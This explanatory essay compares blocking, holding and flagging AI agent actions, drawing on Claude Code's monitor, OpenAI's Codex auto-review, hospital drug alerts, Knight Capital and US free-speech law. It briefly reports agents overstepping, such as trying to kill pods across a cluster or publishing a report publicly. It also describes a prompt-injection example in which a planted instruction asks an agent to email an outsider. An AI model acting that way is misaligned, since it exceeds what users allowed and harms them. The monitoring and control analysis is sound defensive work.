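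Checking in advance produces about four false blocks, which cost $80. Checking afterward produces about five audits, which cost $24, plus whatever harm the auditor can't undo. The monitor misses the same actions either way, and the advance check makes the agent wait. If each check takes 33 seconds, the total wait is a little over nine hours. Dividing the saving from blocking by those hours gives the most that an hour of waiting can cost before the audit becomes the better choice:

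| Recoverable share at the time of the audit | Saving from blocking, before counting the wait | Highest acceptable cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,244 | $899 an hour |
| 0.5 | $4,094 | $447 an hour |
| 0.95 | $359 | $39 an hour |
| 1 | none | audit is always cheaper |

The numbers are only an illustration, because they combine one company's error rates with another group's timings, but they show how the two delays interact. If reviewers are so slow that ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.5, a wait that was too expensive can become worthwhile. If the check takes a tenth of a second, the wait hardly matters, and the limit for files that are 95 percent recoverable rises from $39 to about $12,900 an hour.

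The cost of waiting also depends on whether someone is waiting. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour sits watching the agent, a 33-second check is too expensive for files that are 95 percent recoverable. If the agent works overnight and has until morning to finish, the wait costs almost nothing and the check is worth having.

A hold that needs a person's decision follows the opposite pattern, because the wait is short while the programmer is at the keyboard and long at night. An operator could therefore use quick automated checks while people are watching and slower ones overnight, and save questions that need a person for working hours whenever the action can wait.

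## What happened where blocking was tried?

Holding an action for approval offers no protection if the user approves it without reading. Claude Code used to wait for the user's approval before running most commands that its fixed rules didn't cover. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced these holds with an automated monitor on most subscription plans, and reports how often each method stopped a dangerous command.

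### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

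| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. A person who reviews prompts the way these testers did therefore catches almost nothing that the monitor misses.

People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The more obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the habit of saying yes after many harmless requests. But part of the drop could arise because testers who approve everything quickly see more prompts.

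The effect is large enough to change whether a hold is worth having. Asking a person pays off if

p × r × H > I

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, r is the share of harmful actions the person refuses, H is the harm and I is the cost of the interruption. If p is 0.1 percent, H is $10,000 and an interruption costs $1, the person has to refuse at least 10 percent of harmful actions. On average, Anthropic's testers met that standard at the start of a session but not after fifty prompts.

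The testers weren't protecting their own work, and a programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about ambiguous cases such as "clean up old branches".

It also measured only misses, not false blocks. The monitor had a false-block rate of 0.4 percent in Anthropic's March tests, so it probably did not do well just by blocking a lot, but Anthropic has changed the monitor since then.

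### What users do with their prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone can't show whether they read the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If one in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The planted commands are therefore better evidence.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, people evidently do read some of what an agent shows them, and a plan gives them more to think about than one more shell command in a long series.

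Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without the monitor, many of these users would have no check on their shell commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how bad any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions that used the monitor.

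This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which method to use. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed some of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. One of them, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, turns the monitor off and checks every step himself when an agent is working on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

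The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag more trivial problems in sessions that use the monitor, the share with serious harm will be lower even if the monitor prevents nothing. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but that doesn't solve either problem.

Inside Anthropic, a monitor stopped an agent that tried to kill programs across about two thousand pods (groups of programs that run together on shared machines) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of AI chips. In another case, the monitor stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. After an audit, people could have restarted the training jobs, though perhaps without recovering all their progress. They couldn't have made the report secret again.

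At Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the monitor is doing real work, but false blocks alone could produce that number. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10 percent

Someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out which explanation is right. The engineer at Gusto said the monitor's objections made sense when it stopped him. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose whom to interview.

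Two other customers told Vorwerck that they accept automated decisions about commands but personally approve anything an agent sends to other people in their name, such as emails or comments on a colleague's code.

### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

OpenAI introduced a similar monitor for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside it. A second agent now answers these requests instead of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

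They give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, which they call illustrative because the proportions depend on the kind of work:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Users had to answer three requests instead of the 720 they would have faced under the old system. Much of this reduction came from the sandbox, which limited the possible damage from 93 percent of the actions enough that nobody had to judge them one by one.

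It is unclear how many of the seven denials were correct. Trębacz and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved, and the monitor approved about 99 percent of requests. But people who approve nearly everything are not a very good standard. When the monitor denied a request they had approved, it might have blocked a safe action or caught a danger they overlooked.

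Ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to measure how often the monitor misses them, so OpenAI made up examples in which an agent goes too far: it sends data somewhere the user didn't intend, weakens security settings or does something irreversible. The monitor denied 90.3 percent of these actions. If it does as well on real actions, and all seven of its denials were correct, it would have missed on average fewer than one harmful action among the 720 it reviewed.

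That is probably optimistic. In Anthropic's March tests, the monitor's miss rate was about three times as high on real cases as on synthetic ones, although the two sets also contained different kinds of mistakes. On the other hand, OpenAI's monitor ran on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

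In OpenAI's wider internal use, the agent also found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials. This supports the idea that wrongly blocking a coding agent usually does little harm.

### A near-absolute block in two hospitals

Hospitals have used automated blocks for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software compares the order with the patient's records and may show an alert. The doctor can dismiss a "soft stop" by giving a reason. A "hard stop" either prevents the order entirely or allows it only if a third person overrides the block.

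Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard-stop alert in two Philadelphia hospitals. It applied to orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, doctors see so many warnings that they tend to ignore them, and Strom expected a more forceful alert to work better.

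The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. For one group, the computer blocked any order combining the drugs. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* explains that a doctor could override the block by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. For the other group, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist call the doctor to discuss the combination.

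Doctors who encountered the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2 percent of 194 cases, compared with 13.5 percent of 148 cases in the other group.

But the university's ethics board ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so obviously better that leaving half of the doctors without it would be unethical.

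The block stopped about 85 more orders than usual practice would have (43.7 percent of 194), and one treatment was delayed for about every 21 extra orders stopped. The trial was much too small to show whether this was worthwhile, which depends on how many patients would have bled without the block and how badly.

The trial's main measure also couldn't separate good blocks from bad ones, because it counted a success whenever a doctor gave up on a drug, whether the order was a mistake or the patient needed the drug. The researchers found the delays because the ethics board had insisted that they look out for harm. Doctors could have overridden a block by phoning the pharmacist at any time, but the delays still happened.

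The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reasons. People with HIV, for example, may need the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia.

### Alerts that doctors override

A Yale team later reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. The hard stop worked better in three, and the fourth found no difference. None compared rates of patient harm, which would help most in deciding between them.

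Three of the ten studies that looked at users' experience found that clinicians disliked the hard stops, and some of their records became less accurate or less complete as a result. A block can therefore damage the information a later audit depends on. Clinicians at one hospital did accept the stops, and the researchers thought this was probably because the stops were rare.

Doctors override most soft alerts. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found override rates between 46 and 96 percent. Between 29 and 100 percent of overrides were appropriate, depending on the type of alert, and between 8 and 83 percent of alerts were relevant.

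These ranges are so wide that a high override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the alerts are. If only 8 percent of alerts are relevant, a doctor who made no mistakes might override the other 92 percent. Overriding does harm when it becomes a habit and clinicians miss the alerts that matter, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes.

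The evidence that large numbers of alerts cause this habit is limited, though the idea is well known. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who got more than twenty alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those who got fewer than ten. But these were self-reports, and busy wards may both generate more alerts and tire nurses. The American review rates the evidence on alert fatigue as very weak. Anthropic's experiment is more direct because it measured what people did with a dangerous request after different numbers of harmless ones.

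Showing fewer and better alerts seems to help. The American review describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more of each patient's records produced 93 percent fewer alerts and was more accurate. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports on a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where the software showed alerts only for high-risk combinations. Patients received 12 percent fewer of those combinations. But four of the units hadn't used such alerts before, so the trial mixes the effect of adding useful alerts with that of removing useless ones.

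*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 84 percent of them. The figure was 62 percent for randomized trials and 89 percent for the rest, which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate the benefit. Only about ten studies measured patients' health, and seven of those found an improvement. Alerts fairly clearly change what doctors order, but how often this makes patients healthier is much less clear.

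### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock exchanges handle orders too quickly for people to approve each one. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them.

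Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened there on August 1, 2012.

One of Knight's programs, a router, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. A technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that turned on a new feature on the other servers turned on the old code on this one. Knight had also moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old code could not detect when an order was finished and kept sending orders to exchanges.

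In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders checked them before they reached the router, when nothing was wrong with them yet. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, although even a crude comparison would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to check the user's request and the agent's plan but not the commands it runs.

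Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool tracked trades only after they had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

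Senior staff saw the unwanted shares building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Instead, staff spent most of an hour looking for the cause while the router kept trading.

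In *The New York Times*, Popper (2012) put the cost at about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million, though the actual loss would also have depended on the prices at which Knight could sell.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small next to what Knight had already lost. Neither its financial interest nor its legal duty had been enough to prevent the mistake. The SEC found that Knight had mostly used its reviews to list its existing controls and confirm that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

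### Which trades could the exchange undo?

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in about 140 stocks and canceled trades in six of them, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares jumped to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. *Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'* (2012) reported that the exchange set the cutoff for cancellation at 30 percent above or below the opening price.

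Knight had to honor its trades in the other stocks, including many that had moved prices noticeably. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. It had to sell the shares it had bought by accident, at a loss it first estimated at $440 million.

An exchange can easily cancel a trade, but doing so can hurt the other party. An investor who sold shares to Knight at a good price may already have spent the money on other shares, and canceling the sale would pass some of Knight's loss on to them. How much of a harm can be undone therefore depends partly on who else has relied on the action. An AI agent's mistaken order for office chairs is easy to cancel on the first day, but harder once the supplier has turned down another customer to fill it.

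A fixed line also lets traders know quickly which deals are final. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. She said that new circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading in a stock after a sharp price movement, had also limited the damage. Regulators introduced both measures after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

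American markets thus combine blocking orders in advance, pausing unusual trading and, in limited cases, reversing trades afterward. The pauses and cancellations mostly protected other investors from extreme prices, while only a working block could have prevented most of Knight's losses. Being able to undo an AI agent's worst mistakes may similarly protect customers but do little for the agent's operator.

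### What the three fields have in common, and what they don't

Limited human attention was a problem for coding agents, hospitals and trading firms. It affects flagging as well as holds, because someone has to read the flags. The earlier thresholds assume that an auditor recognizes every harmful action. If the auditor recognizes only a share r of them, the audit recovers ρ × r of the harm instead of ρ.

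In the shared drive example, an audit could undo 95 percent of the harm from a deletion it caught. Suppose the auditor does no better than Anthropic's testers and catches only 13.6 percent of harmful deletions. The audit then undoes about 13 percent of the total harm, but it would have to undo at least 25 percent for flagging ever to be the best choice. The company should therefore either allow a deletion or block it, and the probability of harm above which it should block falls from 2.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Flagging would become useful only if the auditor caught at least 26 percent of harmful deletions.

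A reviewer with time and a full record should do better than a programmer interrupted mid-task, and software can do some of the reading without getting tired. An operator can't assume this, but it can measure r much as Anthropic did, by adding harmless test cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers notice.

The harm from a false block differs by field. A blocked coding agent can often finish its task another way, but a patient who needs warfarin that day may have no good substitute. When Knight's systems failed, it sent clients to rival firms to complete their orders, so an unnecessary shutdown would have lost Knight business, but its customers could probably still have traded.

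These cases also differ in who has the better information. A doctor may have a good reason for a drug combination that the software treats as a mistake, so a hard stop can overrule the person who knows more. At Knight, another part of the order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. The router never received that information, but a block based on it would have been right. With coding agents, the agent has read the files and the user knows what they wanted. Hard limits on quantities, such as the value of trades or the number of deletions, therefore seem safer than hard rules about actions that are sometimes necessary.

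A programmer whose agent stops for no good reason will usually notice and can complain. In Philadelphia, the doctors saw the block, but the patients who went without treatment were unlikely to know that a computer had refused an order. Businesses whose agents deal with customers are often in a similar position, because a customer whose refund never arrives can't tell whether a monitor stopped it. In such cases, the business will learn of only some false blocks from user complaints and has to look for the rest itself.

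## What safeguards should a block carry?

In November 1962, Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of film censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but it prosecuted Freedman for skipping the review, and a court convicted him.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman could challenge the law at his trial because the collateral bar rule protects court orders, not licensing laws. The Court still let states review films in advance, though two justices would have forbidden it. Justice Brennan objected that the law gave the board no deadline, made the theater owner go to court if the board refused a film, and didn't require the court to rule promptly. In the only reported case under the Maryland law, the first court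 ruling took four months and the final ruling, which allowed the film, took six. A theater owner with many other films to show would usually give up on the refused film.

Brennan therefore set conditions for any such system:

- The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to ban it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation.
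- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Under Brennan's conditions, the censor has to act to stop a film, whereas under the old law the theater owner had to act to show it. Brennan didn't say how many days were acceptable, but in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) the Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a case against imports they had seized as obscene, and the courts 60 days to decide it.

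### Clear rules and both sides

The Birmingham ordinance that Fred Shuttlesworth broke in 1963 let officials refuse a parade permit if they thought "decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. When the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969, it said a permit law for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Alabama's highest court had tried to save the ordinance by reading it as a traffic rule, but it did so more than four years after the march, so nobody marching in 1963 could have known the ordinance would be read so narrowly.

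Requiring a decision-maker to give reasons isn't enough if no rule limits what those reasons can be. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public sidewalks. The mayor had to explain a refusal, but the ordinance didn't limit the reasons he could give. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down this power by four votes to three. Justice Brennan pointed out that the mayor could just say a box was not in the public interest, and that an official without fixed criteria can easily invent a justification afterwards. The dissenters would have waited until a mayor abused the power.

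In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court held that officials can't get a court order against speech without notifying the other side, unless they show that they couldn't notify it. A white supremacist party had held a rally in a small Maryland town and announced another for the next evening. Without telling the party or trying to, local officials got a court order that banned its rallies for ten days. Justice Fortas reasoned that a judge who hears from only one side learns only that side's facts, and will find it hard to write an order that goes no further than necessary.

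The Court requires fewer safeguards for permits that don't depend on what anyone will say. Chicago's park district required a permit for events with more than fifty people. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), organizers of rallies for legal marijuana argued that the district had to meet all of Brennan's conditions, including going to court itself whenever it refused a permit. The justices unanimously disagreed, because officials could refuse only on grounds such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. The district still needed clear standards, and a court had to be able to review its decisions. The district's own rules also gave officials at most 28 days to decide and required them to explain each refusal.

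Most actions by AI agents aren't speech, so the lighter conditions in *Thomas* are a sensible minimum for blocking them. But a monitor that blocks a user's letter to a newspaper because of its content should meet conditions closer to Brennan's.

### From courts to monitors

The conditions correspond roughly to these properties of a monitor:

| Condition in speech law | Property of a monitor |
|---|---|
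| A restraint before the court's ruling must be brief | A hold expires, or passes to someone else, at a set time |
| Officials explain a refusal | A block comes with a reason that identifies the rule |
| Standards are definite and known in advance | Users can read the rules before the agent starts |
| A court decides promptly | A user can quickly get a person to reconsider a block |
| A court can review what officials did | The system records every block, with the request behind it |

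The table omits Brennan's burden of proof because it doesn't apply well to monitors. In a film case, doubt favors showing the film, but how a monitor should treat doubt depends on the relative harm of wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing it.

The burden of proof makes more sense for a blocking rule than for each action it blocks. An operator could require whoever maintains the rule to show from the records, every few months, that it prevents more harm than it causes. If they couldn't, the operator would relax the rule or have it flag actions instead of blocking them.

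### Who speaks for the blocked action?

Freedman had a business to protect and a lawyer to argue for him. An AI agent may be able to explain why it proposed an action, but it usually loses nothing if the monitor blocks that action. The agent in Claude Code also can't argue its case, because Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations.

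Anthropic tested two alternative monitors. One also read the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions, and it did worse on cases where agents had gone too far. The other read only the actions, and it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This supports Fortas's point about hearing from both sides, except that the monitor should hear from the user rather than the agent.

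The user can't speak for everyone the action affects, though. A customer waiting for a refund takes no part in the conversation between the shop's employee and the agent. Neither does a colleague who would want the block to stay because the agent is about to delete their files.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users of Claude Code can appeal a block by opening a list of recently blocked actions and retrying one with their own approval. The appeal takes seconds, but the person deciding it is the one who wanted the action. That is fine for the user's own files, but an appeal involving a shared database should go to whoever is responsible for the database. Claude Code also lets a company's administrators block some actions with rules that no user can override.

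### What should happen when a hold expires?

Under Brennan's conditions, a theater may show a film if the censor misses the deadline, whereas Besanson's design for agents blocks an action if the human reviewer misses the deadline.

When a reviewer doesn't answer a question about an agent's action, the monitor should do whatever it would have done without a reviewer. Brennan had good reason to distrust a silent censor, who could suppress a film simply by waiting, but a silent reviewer is more likely to be asleep than stalling. The silence is therefore not evidence of whether the action is harmful.

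Suppose a deletion on the shared drive has a 2 percent chance of being a mistake. With the costs used earlier, the monitor should flag it if an audit could undo 95 percent of the harm, and block it if the files would be permanently lost. If the deletion is put on hold and the hold expires, the same rule should decide whether it goes through with a flag or stays blocked.

If the system blocks an action when its reviewer misses the deadline, the reviewer loses nothing by being slow, a problem that Brennan's rule avoids. An operator can partly correct this by passing the question to a second person halfway through the hold and by counting every expired hold as a block. If reviewers leave 40 of 100 holds unanswered and the system then stops those actions, a report that lists them as "pending" leaves out 40 blocks that nobody decided on.

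Blocks can have time limits. When Claude Code's monitor refuses a connection to a website, it reuses that decision instead of checking each new attempt. The refusal normally lasts until the end of the current turn if a user is present, but in an unattended run it lasts until the run ends. A mistaken refusal therefore lasts longest when no one is there to notice it, which is hard to justify for an overnight job.

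### What follows a block in Claude Code

Claude Code's monitor used to explain each block to the agent. Anthropic says newer versions usually give only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

The agent can still try another approach, but it has to guess why the first was blocked. If the monitor stops a command to delete old shared branches, the reason might be the deletion itself, the fact that the branches are shared or the vagueness of the request. By the standard of the Lakewood case, the change is a step backward. Users can sometimes learn more than the agent, because their notice may name the rule, such as "Production Deploy", and they can look up its full wording.

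Claude Code asks the user for approval after its monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total, and users can't change either limit. Once the user approves an action, the monitor resumes deciding which actions to allow.

This works like an appeal that nobody has to file. Three blocks in a row are also a good sign that something is wrong. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false block, the chance that three particular harmless actions would all be blocked is

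0.004³ ≈ 1 in 16 million

Three blocks in a row nearly always have a common cause. Either the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the monitor is wrong about the whole task. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the company's systems. In that case, approving one action solves little, and someone needs to give the monitor the missing information.

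Unattended jobs have no user to ask. When one reaches either limit, Claude Code no longer ends the job. It refuses the action and lets the agent continue. If the monitor blocked the action by mistake, the agent may still finish the rest of the work. But nobody will learn of a problem from the job ending early, so someone should read the list of blocks in the morning.

### Rules that users can read

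Anthropic publishes the monitor's rules, and users can print the full text with a command. Another command uses an AI model to check the rules users have added for ambiguity and redundancy.

The rules are ordinary sentences that a model interprets, and some are much more definite than others. A ban on force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, is clear, but a ban on "mass deletion" in cloud storage doesn't specify whether deleting fifty files counts. By default, the monitor treats any server with "prod" in its name as a sensitive live system, which is a reasonable guess but may be wrong. A company can replace the guess with a list of its actual live servers. Such a list is about as close as a monitor gets to the definite standards the Court demanded in Shuttlesworth's case.

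Anthropic also separates rules by whether a user can lift them. A "soft" rule lets the monitor allow an action that the user has specifically described. For example, it would allow a force-push if the user said "force-push this branch", but not if they only said "clean up the repo". A "hard" rule applies regardless of what the user says. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outsiders.

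Whoever controls the settings can change a hard rule, but the change has to apply to every case. They can't make an exception for one action because an employee is in a hurry. Suppose a researcher wants an agent to send survey data to a partner university. The company can list the university's server as a trusted destination, so that it no longer counts as an outsider. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and the delay is useful if it makes someone check whether the partner should have the data.

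### A limit that rises after each hold

A monitor can also hold an action without involving a person. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that applies two kinds of limit to an agent.

Some limits, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend, come from the user's request. If an action would break one of these limits, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which one. Other limits come from past runs of similar tasks. The monitor tracks the agent's total actions, the actions that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text the model processes. It sets each limit at the level that 95 percent of past harmless runs stayed below.

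When an action would exceed one of these activity limits, the monitor holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by 50% so it doesn't interrupt the agent at every subsequent step.

In one example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a price quote and email an acknowledgment to a specified address. The request document contains a planted instruction to email an outside auditor as well. The monitor blocks that email because the user named a different recipient. When the agent continues with other parts of the planted task, its activity exceeds the limit, and the monitor prompts it to reconsider. The agent then drops the planted task and finishes the real one.

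Du and colleagues set each limit at a level that about 5 percent of harmless runs will exceed, if new tasks resemble the old ones. With three limits, between 5 and 15 percent of harmless runs will meet at least one hold, depending on how much the limits overlap. That many false alarms would be far too many for a hard block, but is tolerable for a hold that takes the agent a few seconds to answer.

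The weakness is that the agent itself decides whether to continue after each hold. If the first limit is 20 actions and the agent always continues, the limit rises to 30, 45, about 68 and, after four holds, about 101. Claude Code handles a similar question more strictly. Anthropic says that if a user tells it to "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction stays until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the review has happened.

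Du and colleagues mention that a product with a user present could send violations to that user. A reasonable compromise would be to ask the agent at the first hold and a person at the second, so most false alarms would never reach a person.

In tests on four collections of tasks with planted instructions, the system reduced the share of successful attacks on the hardest collection from 38.7 to 16.5 percent, without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. On the other three, at most 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded. These results reflect the combined effect of blocks and holds.

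### Finding mistakes that nobody reports

Appeals correct only the blocks that someone notices and contests. A record covers more, but it can have gaps. When Claude Code's monitor fails to give a usable answer, the system refuses the action and, according to Anthropic, leaves it off the list of recent blocks. The conversation still includes a notice that the action didn't run, but an auditor who used only the list would miss these failures.

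Besanson sets a higher standard for records. For every action, an auditor should be able to tell which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. Such records would show whether the monitor followed its rules. But as he acknowledges, if the rules don't cover a type of harm, the system can pass the audit and still be unsafe.

Even a complete record doesn't show which of the monitor's decisions were mistakes, because a false block looks the same as a correct one, and a miss looks like any other allowed action until someone discovers the damage. To estimate how common these errors are, an operator needs a careful review of random samples of both blocked and allowed actions.

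Suppose a monitor blocks 5,000 actions by a company's agents in a month. Reviewers examine 200 randomly chosen blocks and find that 160 of the actions were harmless. The company can then estimate that about 4,000 of the 5,000 blocks stopped harmless actions and about 1,000 stopped harmful ones.

The allowed actions are much harder to assess. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 of those and find nothing wrong. That sounds reassuring, but if a share s of the allowed actions is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

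(1 − s)ⁿ

If reviewers find no harmful actions in a random sample of 2,000 that the monitor allowed, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 0.15 percent of all allowed actions are harmful (3 divided by the sample size). There could still be nearly 1,500 harmful actions among the 995,000 allowed. Since the monitor stopped about 1,000 harmful actions, it could be missing anywhere from none to 60 percent of the total. To show with the same confidence that it missed fewer than 100, the reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 allowed actions without finding a harmful one.

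A small sample of blocked actions is enough to reveal that a monitor blocks too much, but showing that it misses little takes a lot of work. An operator that reviews equal numbers of blocked and allowed actions will therefore know far more about the monitor's false blocks than about its misses.

The reviewers shouldn't know whether the monitor blocked an action. If they know it did, they will probably look harder for something wrong with the action. Mixing blocked and allowed actions in one queue, with the monitor's decisions hidden, is an easy way to prevent this.

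Random samples are especially important when one check decides what the next one examines. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that read a model's internal activity run first. If they miss something, the later layers may never receive it. OpenAI therefore samples traffic that the first layer has cleared. It audits current internal traffic as well as testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is sensible because tests on old incidents can't uncover a kind of failure that nobody has recorded yet.

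### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these safeguards by law, but only for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and essential public services. This category would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that tidies a programmer's code branches.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Other articles require the companies that supply and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

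Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. The system's design must also help them stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, a danger closely related to approval fatigue. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a business could meet it with an automated monitor and a trained employee who can step in.

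These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Both articles mainly address the danger that an AI system does something harmful and nobody can stop it or find out what happened. If a monitor wrongly blocks someone's agent, the logs may help that person prove the mistake, but neither article gives them a right to appeal or to get an answer by a set deadline.
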